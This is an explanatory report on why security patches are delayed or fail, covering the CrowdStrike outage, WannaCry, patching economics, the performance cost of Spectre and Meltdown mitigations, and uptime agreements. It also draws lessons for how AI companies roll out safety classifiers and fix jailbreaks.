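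Garrity is more sceptical. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited roughly 200 vulnerabilities within a month of publication, about the same as in earlier periods, although the number of published vulnerabilities had grown sharply. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers found with the help of AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. However, that count ended in June, before the release of GLM 5.3 and the attack on the print-management software. It also measures how often attackers use vulnerabilities found with AI, not how quickly AI can turn a patch into an attack.

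### Where the weeks go

In a hospital, a security patch may affect a database that several departments use, a program from an outside supplier and a machine that cannot be restarted while a patient is connected to it. For *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), Dissanayake and colleagues followed 132 delayed patching tasks in two healthcare organisations over four years and sat in on the meetings where eight teams planned their patches. Coordination between people was the most prominent cause of delay, and most delays came when the teams were deploying the patch, after they had found and assessed it.

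Coordination takes time because the people who know about the danger often do not control the machine. A security team may have to ask a server team to install the patch, and the server team then needs each program's owner to agree to an interruption. One late answer can hold up everyone else. If the patch requires another update first, the process may start again with different people.

Testing adds to the delay. An organisation that runs an unusual combination of programs cannot assume the software maker has tested the patch with that combination. The organisation can test the patch on a copy of its system, but the copy costs money and may differ from the real system in the detail that causes the fault.

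Many patches also require a restart, so organisations save them for agreed maintenance periods, perhaps one night a month. A patch released the day after one of these waits most of a month, even if everyone approves it immediately. Restarting devices at the edge of a network is particularly disruptive. For example, restarting the one that staff use to connect from home disconnects all of them. Tenable (2025), a security company that contributed data to Verizon's 2025 report, noted that such devices accounted for 22% of the breaches that involved a known vulnerability, up from 3% a year earlier, and that patches for them often lagged by months.

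Old systems can be impossible to patch. The maker may have stopped issuing fixes, or a hospital scanner costing hundreds of thousands of pounds may work only with an outdated version of Windows. The hospital can disconnect the scanner from the network, which protects it but makes it less useful, or leave it connected and accept the risk.

Some organisations accept the interruption instead. In October 2026, some operators in Europe and elsewhere took their sites offline because of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, according to EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026).

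More staff would shorten some of these delays but not all. Abbasi writes that Verizon suggested its figures may show something like a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on how fast any process can go while people have to sort the warnings, wait for maintenance periods and approve each change.

### How often do fixes go wrong?

Administrators who delay a patch because it might break something have some reason to. Beattie and colleagues found that vendors had revised or withdrawn about 18% of patches around the year 2000. Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, later examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They estimated that about 7% of the fixes did not fully fix the vulnerability and nearly 5% damaged the software in some way.

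Only the second number is a reason to wait. An incomplete patch usually still leaves the customer safer than no patch, and the customer can install the rest of the fix when it arrives. The main danger is that the customer may think the problem is over and stop watching for attacks. A harmful patch can stop a business from working. However, the fixes came from open-source projects, so the rate may be different for a company like Microsoft. "Damaged" also covers anything from a small fault to a crash.

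The worst failure of this kind came from the security company CrowdStrike on July 19, 2024. Its Falcon program monitors computers for signs of an attack and regularly receives new detection rules. That morning's rules for Windows made Falcon look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, so it read memory that it should not have. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed, according to Microsoft. Many could not start properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

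The update was not a security patch, but CrowdStrike sent it out quickly for the same reason, to protect customers from new methods of attack. Cautious customers could stay a version or two behind on the main program, but this did not help them because the detection rules went to everyone at once. A trial on 1% of the machines would have shown the fault within minutes, and CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such rules in stages. A short delay would have prevented nearly all of the damage, so the outage does not justify leaving a patch uninstalled for six weeks.

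### What waiting cost in 2017

On March 14, 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. A month later, a group called the Shadow Brokers published an attack on the flaw that the US National Security Agency had developed. On May 12, 59 days after the patch, criminals released WannaCry, a program that used the attack to lock people's files and demand payment. An organisation that patched at the median speed in Verizon's latest figures would have finished 16 days before WannaCry's release, but many organisations had still not installed the patch.

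WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and one widely quoted estimate put the losses at $4 billion. The National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and led the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Hospital trusts had received warnings in March and April to install the patch. Most of the infected machines in the health service ran Windows 7 and could have had the patch in March, although people often blame the outbreak on hospitals that still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported.

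The estimates for WannaCry and the CrowdStrike outage are similar, although they are rough and cover different groups of victims. An administrator who remembers only one of them will probably draw the wrong lesson. Patching within two or three weeks would have stopped WannaCry and still left time to discover most faulty updates. The attacks of 2026 leave less time for this compromise, since the agents that attacked the print-management software needed only four days from publication.

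### Why users patch too little

WannaCry was a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to the next, so each unpatched computer put other users at risk as well as its owner. August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, built an economic model of this problem. In the model, the risk to a user who does not patch grows with the number of other unpatched users, because an attack can spread from more machines. The user weighs that personal risk against the trouble of patching and ignores the risk to everyone else.

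A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 1,000 people each run a program on one machine. Patching costs each of them $60, and anyone who doesn't patch expects to lose 20 cents for every unpatched machine, including their own. If nobody patched, each person would expect to lose $200, so people begin to patch. They stop when 300 machines are still unpatched, because the expected loss has then fallen to $60, the same as the cost of patching. One more patch would save the person who installed it $60 and the other 299 about $60 in total. The group would gain about $120 for a cost of $60, but nobody has a reason to install the patch because their own saving would only cover the cost.

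The total cost at this point is $60,000, since everybody either pays $60 to patch or expects to lose that much. Forcing all 1,000 people to patch would also cost $60,000, so a mandate gains nothing. The lowest total is $55,500, with 850 people patching and 150 running the risk. A rebate of $30 for each person who patches would bring this about, because people would then go on patching until the expected loss fell to $30. (The rebate itself moves money from one person to another, so it does not count towards the total.)

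In the full model, users value the software differently and may choose not to use it. Those who get the most from the software also lose the most in an attack, so they patch. Those who value it less use it without patching, and those who value it least don't use it. Mandatory patching causes some of the middle group to stop using software that was useful to them.

For paid software, August and Tunca found that a rebate is best when both the security risk and the cost of patching are high, whether the aim is to benefit society or to maximise the vendor's profit. If either is low, it is better to let users decide for themselves whether to patch. For free software, a tax on use usually works best, because many users value the software too little to patch it, and the tax makes some of them stop using it. A rebate does better only when risk and patching cost are both low. Mandatory patching was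 not the best policy in any of these cases.

These results depend on attacks that spread through unpatched machines. If a criminal steals data from one targeted company, other companies' failure to patch makes little difference. The harm to others then falls on the customers whose data the company held, and a rebate set to slow worms would be the wrong size.

### Should the maker share the cost or the damage?

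How often a software maker releases patches also affects how quickly customers install them. If releases are very frequent, customers who find each installation expensive will skip some and install several together later. In the meantime, attackers can study the published patches. *Security Patch Management: Share the Burden or Share the Damage?* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models a vendor that chooses how often to release patches and a firm that chooses how often to install them. In the model, the total loss is lowest when the firm installs each batch as it comes out. If the vendor and the firm each set their own schedule, the two may not match, because each considers only its own costs.

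The paper compares two remedies. Under cost sharing, the vendor pays part of the firm's cost of installing patches, so the firm is willing to install them more often. This can align the two schedules and produce the best combined result for both sides. Under liability, the vendor pays part of the damage from attacks. The vendor then has a reason to release patches sooner, but the firm has less reason to install them because it expects compensation. Liability alone therefore cannot produce the best result unless the schedules already matched. Adding liability to a good cost-sharing arrangement brings no further improvement.

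Publicity can also push vendors to release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) compared vulnerabilities that became public while the vendor was still working on a patch with others that stayed secret for longer. The data came from the website SecurityFocus and from CERT, a US centre that receives reports of vulnerabilities and warns vendors privately before publishing them. The researchers estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For a vendor with a steady 1% chance of releasing its patch each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

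The researchers could not randomly choose which vulnerabilities became public. They controlled for differences such as severity, but some vulnerabilities may have become public because people were already worried about them, and vendors might have patched those quickly anyway. Still, such differences are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large, and a second dataset gave similar results.

Early disclosure can speed up patches and still be a bad idea, because attackers read the announcements too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on decoy computers and found that releasing a patch for a previously secret vulnerability caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Today's AI models probably make that spike come sooner. Disclosure helps most when the vendor is slow to release patches and its customers install them quickly, but Verizon's figures suggest that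 many customers take a long time to install them.

### What carries over to AI companies

Hosted AI models avoid much of this delay because customers have nothing to install. Criminals also can't download the new classifier and compare it with the old one, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox's code, though anyone with an account can probe it to learn what it blocks. Developers who publish a model's weights have neither advantage.

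Faulty fixes are a danger for AI companies too. A company that sends a new filter to every user at once takes the same risk that CrowdStrike took with its update in July 2024, though a bad filter is easier to withdraw because nobody has to repair each user's computer by hand. However, crashed computers attract attention within minutes, while a filter that wrongly blocks one chemistry question in five might go unnoticed for days unless the company measures how often questions are blocked.

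The economics of harm to others applies most directly to AI companies. A company that leaves a jailbreak open resembles the user in August and Tunca's model, because it avoids the cost of the fix while other people bear most of the risk. Competition gives it more reason to delay, since programmers who are tired of having harmless requests blocked can move to a rival that has not fixed the same weakness. The company then loses revenue, and if attackers move to the rival too, the public gains little protection.

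The case for liability is stronger for hosted AI than in the model of Cavusoglu and colleagues, where liability failed partly because it gave the customer less reason to install the patch. A company that hosts an AI model both makes and installs the fix, and the victim of an attack usually has nothing to install, so making the company pay for the damage would not weaken anyone else's reason to act. But it may be impossible to prove that a particular model helped an attacker, and the damage from a disaster could exceed everything the company owns. A company that expects to pay for only part of the damage will still wait too long to install a fix.

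Arora and colleagues' result suggests that AI companies would also fix weaknesses faster if they expected publicity. A researcher could report a jailbreak to the company privately and publish it after a set time. Publishing after the fix is less dangerous than with ordinary software, because customers don't have to install the fix themselves. But the same technique may work on other companies' models, and a slightly changed version may get past the new filter.

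Outsiders also know much less about how long AI companies take to fix flaws. Verizon can count unpatched machines because vulnerabilities in ordinary software have public catalogue numbers and scanners can detect them. Markovic notes that providers of online services often don't request a catalogue number when they fix flaws that AI has found. Jailbreaks have no equivalent of Verizon's annual report, so the public usually learns how long one went unfixed only if the company or the person who found it publishes the dates.

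## What did Spectre and Meltdown show about fixes that slow everything down?

An ordinary security patch usually interrupts work once, when it is installed. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that researchers made public in January 2018, needed fixes that slow a computer for as long as it runs, much as a new classifier burdens an AI model's users every day. Engineers could measure the slowdown closely, and several times they decided that part of the protection did not justify it.

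### How processors leaked secrets

A processor can spend hundreds of cycles (the ticks of its internal clock) waiting for one value from main memory. If the next step depends on that value, the processor predicts the outcome from past runs and carries on. Engineers call this speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back. But any data it fetched in the meantime stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. A program can work out what is in the cache by timing its reads.

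*Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) explains the first Spectre attack step by step. Suppose the operating system holds a list of 100 items and checks that any position a program asks for is inside the list. The attacker asks for valid positions many times, so the processor starts predicting that the check will succeed. The attacker then pushes the list's length out of the cache, which slows the next check, and asks for a position far past the end of the list, where part of a password is stored.

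While it waits for the length, the processor reads one character of the password and uses that character's numeric code to choose which entry of a second list to load. For a capital S, whose code is 83, it loads entry 83. The check then fails and the processor discards the character, but entry 83 is still in the cache. The attacker times a read of every entry, finds that entry 83 loads fastest, and moves on to the next character.

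Meltdown is simpler than Spectre. When a program tried to read the operating system's memory directly, vulnerable processors, mostly Intel's, briefly computed with the forbidden value before blocking the attempt.

Turning off speculation would stop these attacks but make processors far slower. Most fixes instead do extra work each time the processor crosses a security boundary, such as the one between a program and the kernel, the core of the operating system. On an Intel Broadwell processor from 2014, Behrens found that the instructions for entering the kernel and returning took 89 cycles. The Meltdown fix switches the processor's map of memory on entry and again on exit, and each switch adds about 206 cycles. A fix for a later family of Intel flaws clears some internal buffers on exit, which adds another 610 cycles.

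On that 2.4 GHz processor, a program that entered the kernel 100,000 times a second would lose about 4% of its time to these two fixes, while one that entered it 1,000 times a second would lose about 0.04%.

### Who paid, and how much

Behrens, Belay and Kaashoek (2022), in *Performance Evolution of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured the total slowdown from the fixes on eight processors, five from Intel and three from AMD, with designs dating from 2014 to 2021. They ran each test with Linux's standard fixes on, then turned them off one at a time to see how much slowdown each had caused. Scores varied by a couple of percent between identical runs, so they repeated each test until the margin of error was small.

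The slowdown from the fixes shrank most on LEBench, a set of tests that constantly calls on the operating system. It fell from more than 30% on older Intel processors to less than 3% on the latest ones. The Meltdown fix alone accounted for about 10% on the older chips. The improvement came mainly because newer processors no longer had the flaws that required the slowest fixes. AMD's processors had never had some of those flaws. Newer processors rarely ran the same fix much faster.

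Newer processors did not reduce the slowdown in web browsers. A browser runs code from many websites and has to stop each site from reading the others' data. In a test of JavaScript, the language that most web pages use, the fixes slowed Firefox by 15% to 25% on old and new processors alike. No processor maker had fixed the underlying flaw in hardware. Before every access to a list, Firefox runs an added instruction that changes the requested position to zero if it lies outside the list. This slows Firefox by about 4%, and a similar check on types of data slows it by about 6%.

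Some of the remaining browser slowdown came from Speculative Store Bypass Disable, a processor mode that Linux switched on automatically for Firefox and certain other programs that restrict themselves. Linux stopped doing this by default in January 2022 because developers changed their minds about the risk, and that part of the slowdown went away.

The effects of the fixes varied so much that most users could have learned very little about their own computers from a single average. For programs that mostly calculate, such as one that prices financial contracts, the standard fixes usually changed performance by less than half a percent. Forcing on another fix, Speculative Store Bypass Disable, slowed the same programs by as much as 34%, and the slowdown was growing on newer processors. One fix made some programs faster because it replaced an old shortcut that no longer helped on modern processors.

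### The costs came back

In his January 2022 thesis, Behrens wrote that the attacks found over the previous three years had all received quick hardware fixes or could be blocked with almost no slowdown. He was optimistic if this continued. That July, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Retbleed, which defeated a common Spectre fix on many older processors. They measured an overhead of 14% for the AMD patch and 39% for the Intel one. Downfall, disclosed in 2023, was a leak in an Intel instruction that gathers scattered values from memory. Intel said that its fix could slow some work by up to 50%, though programs that rarely used the instruction would hardly slow down.

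Some slowdowns were worse. Phoronix's *The Brutal Performance Impact From Mitigating The LVI Vulnerability* reported that researchers' prototypes of a full fix for a 2020 flaw, which mainly threatened Intel's protected memory areas, made programs 2 to 19 times slower. Other slowdowns have been small. HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short* reported that the ETH Zurich team, after finding another Intel flaw in 2025, measured a slowdown of up to 2.7% from Intel's microcode update and between 1.6% and 8.3% from various software alternatives.

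Small slowdowns can add up as developers add more fixes. On AMD's Zen 4 processors, which first went on sale in 2022, researchers recently measured a combined overhead of 114% for LEBench and an average of 33% for server programs. The tests may differ in detail from those of Behrens and colleagues, but the fall in overhead to under 3% did not last.

One reason is that researchers keep breaking the fixes. *TONTOU*, by Trujillo and Yan, describes how AMD responded to Retbleed with a new way of protecting the "return" instructions that end each piece of a program. Another attack, Inception, defeated it, so AMD replaced it with a second method. In August 2026 Trujillo and Yan published an attack on that method too. They timed an interruption to fall after the kernel cleaned the processor's predictions but before it used them.

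AMD decided to patch the kernel against this attack. Intel confirmed the behaviour on its own processors but did not consider a fix necessary, and Arm said it does not actively protect against this category of attack. All three companies had the same research, although its full demonstration of data theft was on an AMD chip.

Randal (2023) argues in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that older fixes remain the most popular even though newer proposals protect more and slow the machine less. A developer who adopts a crude fix in an emergency may still be running it years later.

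### January 2018: Intel withdraws a fix

The second variant of Spectre misdirects the processor's predictions about where a program will jump next. Fixing it required new microcode, low-level instructions that Intel can update in processors it has already sold. Google researchers had told Intel about the flaws in June 2017. The flaws became public on January 3, 2018, about a week earlier than planned, and the next day Intel said it expected to issue updates for more than 90% of its recent processors by the end of the following week.

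On January 11, Intel acknowledged that some updated computers were restarting unexpectedly. The first reports involved two processor families, but within a week Intel had found the problem in several others. On January 22 it told computer makers, cloud companies and users to stop installing the microcode. Microsoft then released an emergency Windows update that switched off the protection against Spectre's second variant. Microsoft said it knew of no attacks on customers through that flaw. Intel began releasing corrected microcode in February.

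The decision was easy to defend with the break-even method. The restarts were already happening and could destroy unsaved work, while an attack was only a possibility. Withdrawing the fix also removed less protection than it might have, because Microsoft could turn it off and leave the Meltdown fix running. If the two fixes had been inseparable, users would have had to choose between unstable computers and no protection.

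### November 2018: Linux makes an expensive fix conditional

Many processors let two programs run on one core at the same time, which Intel calls hyperthreading. The two programs share the core's predictions, so one can try to cause wrong predictions in the other. A microcode feature called STIBP prevents this, and in autumn 2018 Linux's developers turned it on for every program in the upcoming version, 4.20. They also added it to versions already in use.

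The fixes slowed some applications by 30% to 50% on one of Intel's fastest desktop processors, according to Naked Security, a news site run by the security company Sophos. In January, people had expected the fixes to slow most users' computers by a few percent.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over its code, objected on November 18. In *STIBP by default.. Revert?*, Torvalds (2018) complained that nobody had mentioned how large the slowdown was when discussing the change. With losses of 50% on some work, he wrote, "people need to start asking themselves whether it was worth it". He said security-conscious people already turned hyperthreading off, so the new default slowed down everyone else for protection they had not sought. He wanted Linux to choose a fast default, warn users once, and let anyone worried about a "theoretical issue" accept the slowdown.

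Torvalds had a precedent in L1TF, another Intel flaw. Linux already left the fullest protection against it off by default because of how much it slowed systems, according to the kernel documentation hosted by Toradex.

Jiri Kosina, who had written the STIBP change, replied the same day that his own benchmarks were too noisy to settle the matter, and recalled press figures of 3% to 20%. Kosina (2018), in *STIBP by default.. Revert?*, also opposed simply removing the protection, because users could then protect themselves only by turning off hyperthreading, which might be even slower for some work. He preferred a proposal that kept the protection available without imposing it on everyone.

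The developers did roughly that. They removed the version that slowed everything down from the older releases, according to Phoronix's *STIBP Patches Updated One Last Time Before Heading To Linux 4.20*. Gleixner (2018) then set the default in *x86/speculation* so that a program could turn on the protection. Corbet (2018) described the aim in *Taming STIBP* as protecting the programs that need it without slowing down the rest.

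Torvalds's complaint about the discussion seems at least as important as his view of the risk. If anyone had run the obvious benchmarks first, the conditional version could have come out from the start. His point about people who had already turned hyperthreading off holds however likely an attack is, because they would gain little from the new default. His argument that the danger is theoretical is weaker, because someone on a shared server may not know that they need to ask for protection.

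### 2025: Ubuntu removes a second layer

Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use a graphics processor for calculation, had Spectre fixes in addition to those in the Linux kernel. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind the Linux-based system Ubuntu, decided with Intel to build Compute Runtime without its own fixes, making it up to 20% faster.

Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, quotes the reasons for disabling them. The kernel already dealt with Spectre, and the software would warn anyone running a modified kernel without that protection. The extra fixes therefore no longer offered "enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Club386's *Intel Arc GPUs gain 20% compute performance when disabling security mitigations* reported that Intel was already shipping its own copies of the software without these fixes. The change affected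 only programs that calculate through two specific interfaces, so most games would not run faster.

Schneier, a security expert, agreed with the decision because Spectre attacks are hard to carry out and criminals have much easier methods. Several of his readers disagreed. One quoted a warning that the change might open "an unknown avenue for attack", and another objected that Schneier was assuming researchers had already found the worst attacks. Ubuntu removed only a duplicate layer and kept the kernel's protection, which weakens the second objection. The change gives up protection only against attacks that the duplicate would have caught and the kernel would miss, and neither company knew of any.

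### Turning the fixes off by threat

Linux users have long been able to disable nearly all of these fixes by starting the computer with the setting "mitigations=off". Since 2025 they have also been able to choose which fixes to use based on the kind of attacker they face. The Linux kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls* divides the threats into five groups. Some involve virtual machines, the separate simulated computers that cloud companies rent to customers.

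| Setting | Attack | Who can consider disabling the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| User-to-kernel | A program reads the kernel's memory | People who run no untrusted programs |
| User-to-user | A program reads another program's memory | The same people |
| Guest-to-host | A virtual machine reads the memory of the computer it runs on | Operators who host no untrusted virtual machines |
| Guest-to-guest | A virtual machine reads another one's memory | Operators who host only trusted virtual machines, or a single one |
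| Cross-thread | A program or virtual machine attacks another on the same core | Operators who keep untrusted work from sharing a core |

By default, Linux leaves the first four protections on where they apply, and protects against cross-thread attacks as far as it can without disabling hyperthreading. A stricter setting disables hyperthreading on processors where the protection requires it. When researchers discover a new flaw, Linux's developers assign it to these groups, so administrators do not have to study each flaw and choose again.

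The groups of fixes depend on one another. The kernel can reach all of a computer's memory, so disabling the user-to-kernel fixes also weakens the barrier between programs. A cloud company that rents space to strangers needs nearly all of the protections, while a laboratory whose cluster runs only its own software may need none. One of Schneier's readers described turning the fixes off on home computers that run AI models and never connect to the internet, but keeping them on a laptop used for browsing. The reader reported performance gains of up to 30%, although the results of Behrens and colleagues suggest that purely numerical work often gains almost nothing.

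Ordinary laptop users are harder to advise. Their computers run code from every website they visit, but browsers have their own defences, and according to the kernel documentation, attackers have generally not been able to exploit these flaws from inside a browser. That could change, because in September 2026 researchers disclosed Branch Target Reuse, which *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as an attack on the compilers in web browsers, programming-language software and the kernel. Someone whose computer already feels fast enough has little reason to risk turning the fixes off.

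### What the lack of known attacks means

No major theft of data through Spectre or Meltdown is publicly known after almost nine years. This could mean that the fixes worked, that nobody noticed the thefts, or that the fixes were excessive, as people who dislike the slowdown argue.

The fixes made the attacks harder. Meltdown's discoverers read memory at up to 503 kilobytes a second on an unprotected computer, while Trujillo and Yan managed 5.47 bytes a second against current defences on an AMD processor. The two attacks exploit different flaws on different chips, but the gap is very large. At Trujillo and Yan's speed, copying a gigabyte would take almost six years, so the attacker has to know where to look, and their program located the file of scrambled passwords in only five of ten attempts. Attacks can still be faster where defences are weaker. Researchers read kernel memory at 338 bytes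 a second on a RISC-V processor, a newer type, according to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026).

Protection cannot be the whole explanation, though, because many computers go unpatched for months, as WannaCry showed. If Spectre had been a convenient way to steal data from ordinary computers, criminals could have used it on the unpatched ones. They probably had little reason to, since stolen passwords and ordinary software bugs were easier to use. This supports Schneier's view for most personal computers and small businesses.

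The evidence is much weaker for cloud computing, where an attacker can rent space beside a valuable target. Cloud companies installed the first fixes early, leaving few unprotected targets to show what would have happened without them. Reading memory this way also leaves few traces. If there had been 20 successful thefts and investigators had a 2% chance of detecting each, they would have had about a 67% chance of detecting none, so the lack of reports would be little evidence against the thefts. If they had a 50% chance of detecting each, the chance of detecting none would be about one in a million.

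Cloudflare runs small programs for many customers on shared computers. In August 2026 researchers showed that one such program could steal a login token from another at up to 12 bits a second, 360 times the speed of a 2021 attack. The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* reported that Cloudflare had since strengthened its defences and had found no sign of real attacks in the previous three years. The researchers considered the old defence inadequate, though apparently nobody had exploited it. Cloudflare still had good reason to replace it, because the researchers had published a method that others could copy.

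### What carries over to AI models

The Linux episode is the closest match to deploying a new AI safeguard. Developers turned on a broad protection for everyone, found that it severely slowed some people's systems, and narrowed it within weeks without abandoning it. An AI company can narrow its safeguards in the same way by measuring, before release, how much performance each group of users loses. Biologists may lose far more than other users, just as a fix that didn't slow a calculation at all could slow a file server by a third. Redesign can also make a protection much less burdensome, as it has for some AI classifiers.

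Letting users decide whether to disable a fix works less well for AI. Someone who disables Spectre fixes on their own computer mainly endangers their own secrets, while disabling a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons may endanger strangers. An AI developer is more like a cloud company, which cannot let one customer switch off the protections that keep another customer's data safe. The developer can still relax a safeguard for a particular laboratory, but it has to check who is asking.

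The losses also differ in kind. A slower processor gives the same answer a little later, and a company that loses 10% of its computing capacity can restore it by buying about 11% more machines. But a researcher whose question an AI model refuses cannot get an answer by buying more of the same service.

In both fields, people can measure the drawbacks of a protection far better than the harm it prevents. Behrens and colleagues could state the slowdown from a single fix with a margin of error, but they could not measure by experiment how many thefts it had stopped. An AI company can count blocked requests and test whether a classifier stops a known jailbreak, but it can't learn from this how many of the people it blocked would have hurt anyone. Torvalds weighed a visible 50% loss of speed against a danger nobody had seen, and chose speed. That was reasonable when the likely harm was a stolen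 password on a shared computer and users could still turn the protection on. The same reasoning would be dangerous for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the epidemic might be the first clear evidence of the harm.

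## How do uptime targets affect decisions about safety fixes?

Companies that run online services usually know how many minutes their service was down last month, and many owe customers a refund if the total is too high. They rarely have a comparable figure for the harm a fix prevented. This can make managers reluctant to install a fix that might interrupt the service.

Companies state uptime, or availability, as a percentage. A service with a target of 99.9% can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days.

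| Uptime target | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36 hours |
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.5% | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes |

If each security patch needs a 20-minute restart, an administrator with a 99.9% target can install two in a month but not three.

A service-level agreement (SLA) is a contract, or part of one, that promises a level of service and usually sets a refund for falling short. Many SLAs exclude planned maintenance. For example, Sanity, a company that sells software for managing website content, promises business customers at least 99.9% uptime in its *Service Level Agreement*, "except for scheduled maintenance and upgrades", and restarts the count on the first of each month. Under terms like these, an emergency restart tonight would probably count as downtime, while the same restart in next week's maintenance period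 would not. A 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month, so a company that has used those up by the 25th also has a reason to put off a risky fix until the 1st. The exclusion is fair to customers, who can plan around an announced interruption, but it gives the company a financial reason to wait however serious the danger is.

### Google's error budget

Google's engineers use an uptime target to decide when a team may change its software. They call the permitted failures an error budget. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an invented online game with a target of 99.9% of requests succeeding. If players send a million requests in four weeks, 1,000 may fail. The team can release new versions as planned while failures over the past four weeks stay within this budget. If failures exceed it, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs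 of the most serious bugs until the service is back within its target.

The rule applies to releases because they are risky. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, and Google Cloud (2018) lists new software versions among the company's top sources of outages, though it treats freezing releases as a last resort.

Suppose a faulty release causes 600 failures on day 5 and another causes 500 on day 12. The total is 1,100, so the team stops releasing. If nothing else goes wrong, the freeze lasts until day 33, when the first 600 failures are more than four weeks old. A safety filter ready on day 14 would wait 19 days if the team treated it as an ordinary change.

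The exception for security fixes is meant to prevent this, and Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* contains a similar one. But people may disagree about whether a change to an AI model's behaviour counts as a security fix. A patch for a flaw that lets attackers take over a server clearly does, but a filter for questions about viruses, or a new system prompt to stop a chatbot flattering its users, might not. Under Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles such disputes, which also takes time. An AI company could avoid these disputes by naming safety fixes in the exception.

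Even then, any failures the fix causes use up the budget, so a team with only 100 failures left has a reason to hold it back. A team with 900 left can release a hurried filter knowing that a fault affecting 800 requests would not break the target, but a manager who expects perfect uptime would never accept that risk. The exception should lift only the freeze. The team should still try the fix on a small share of traffic first, because urgent security releases can cause outages themselves, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

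### Do uptime targets really delay fixes?

Shostack writes in *Effective Patch Management*, a set of slides for system administrators, that "IT is rated on measured uptime" and "Security is rated on break-ins", and that "huge fights" follow. In one example, patching 1,000 machines by hand costs $100,000 and the attack would cost $105,000. If the attack is certain to happen without the patch, the company gains $5,000 by patching. But the administrators bear the whole cost, and the security staff get the credit.

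Shostack was describing experience, not measurements. No published study seems to have compared how quickly organisations with strict and loose uptime targets patch. The comparison would be difficult because organisations with strict targets may also own spare machines, which let them patch one machine while another does the work. Organisations with strict targets could therefore patch faster.

A company can abandon a security practice because it once interrupted the service. Microsoft used to replace its digital signing keys by hand, according to a 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated major incidents for the US government. It stopped in 2021, after the procedure contributed to a major cloud outage, and had not yet automated the work. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a key created in 2016 to forge logins and read the email of more than 500 people, including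 the US Commerce Secretary. The stolen key would probably have been useless if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. This is a single case, and Microsoft was reacting to an outage rather than a numerical uptime target.

### What AI companies promise and record

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* commits Google to 99.5% monthly uptime for its Gemini models on that platform, or 95% for certain models. A customer who gets less can claim 10% of the month's bill, rising to 50% if uptime falls below 95%. The customer must file the claim within 30 days and supply records of the failures.

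The definition of downtime is generous to Google. It counts only periods of at least five consecutive minutes in which more than 5% of valid requests return a server error. Uptime would therefore be 100% even if 4% of requests failed all month, or if the whole service failed for four minutes in every ten.

OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* offers 99.9% uptime to large customers who reserve capacity in advance, and a diagram there gives 99.5% for customers who pay as they go. Anthropic's *Service tiers* describes ordinary access as "best-effort" and gives no percentage. Anthropic has a 99.5% target for customers who bought priority access, but it no longer sells that access, and the target excludes its newest models. Large customers of any of these companies may have negotiated other terms.

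OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their recorded uptime. The table converts their percentages into downtime over 90 days. An API lets customers' software use a model.

| Service | Period | Recorded uptime | Downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 2 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 18 hours |
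| claude.ai | 90 days to June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 25 hours |
| Claude API | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 12 hours |
| claude.ai | 90 days to August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 14 hours |

These figures do not show that OpenAI's service was that much more reliable. OpenAI (2026) averages its uptime over all models, customer tiers and types of error, so one model can fail for hours and barely change the average. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) counted roughly 166 incidents on the company's status page in about nine months, including four in four days that July. Companies also decide what to log. In November, Anthropic (2026) listed four minutes of overload errors on its newest models, an interruption too short to count under Google's contract.

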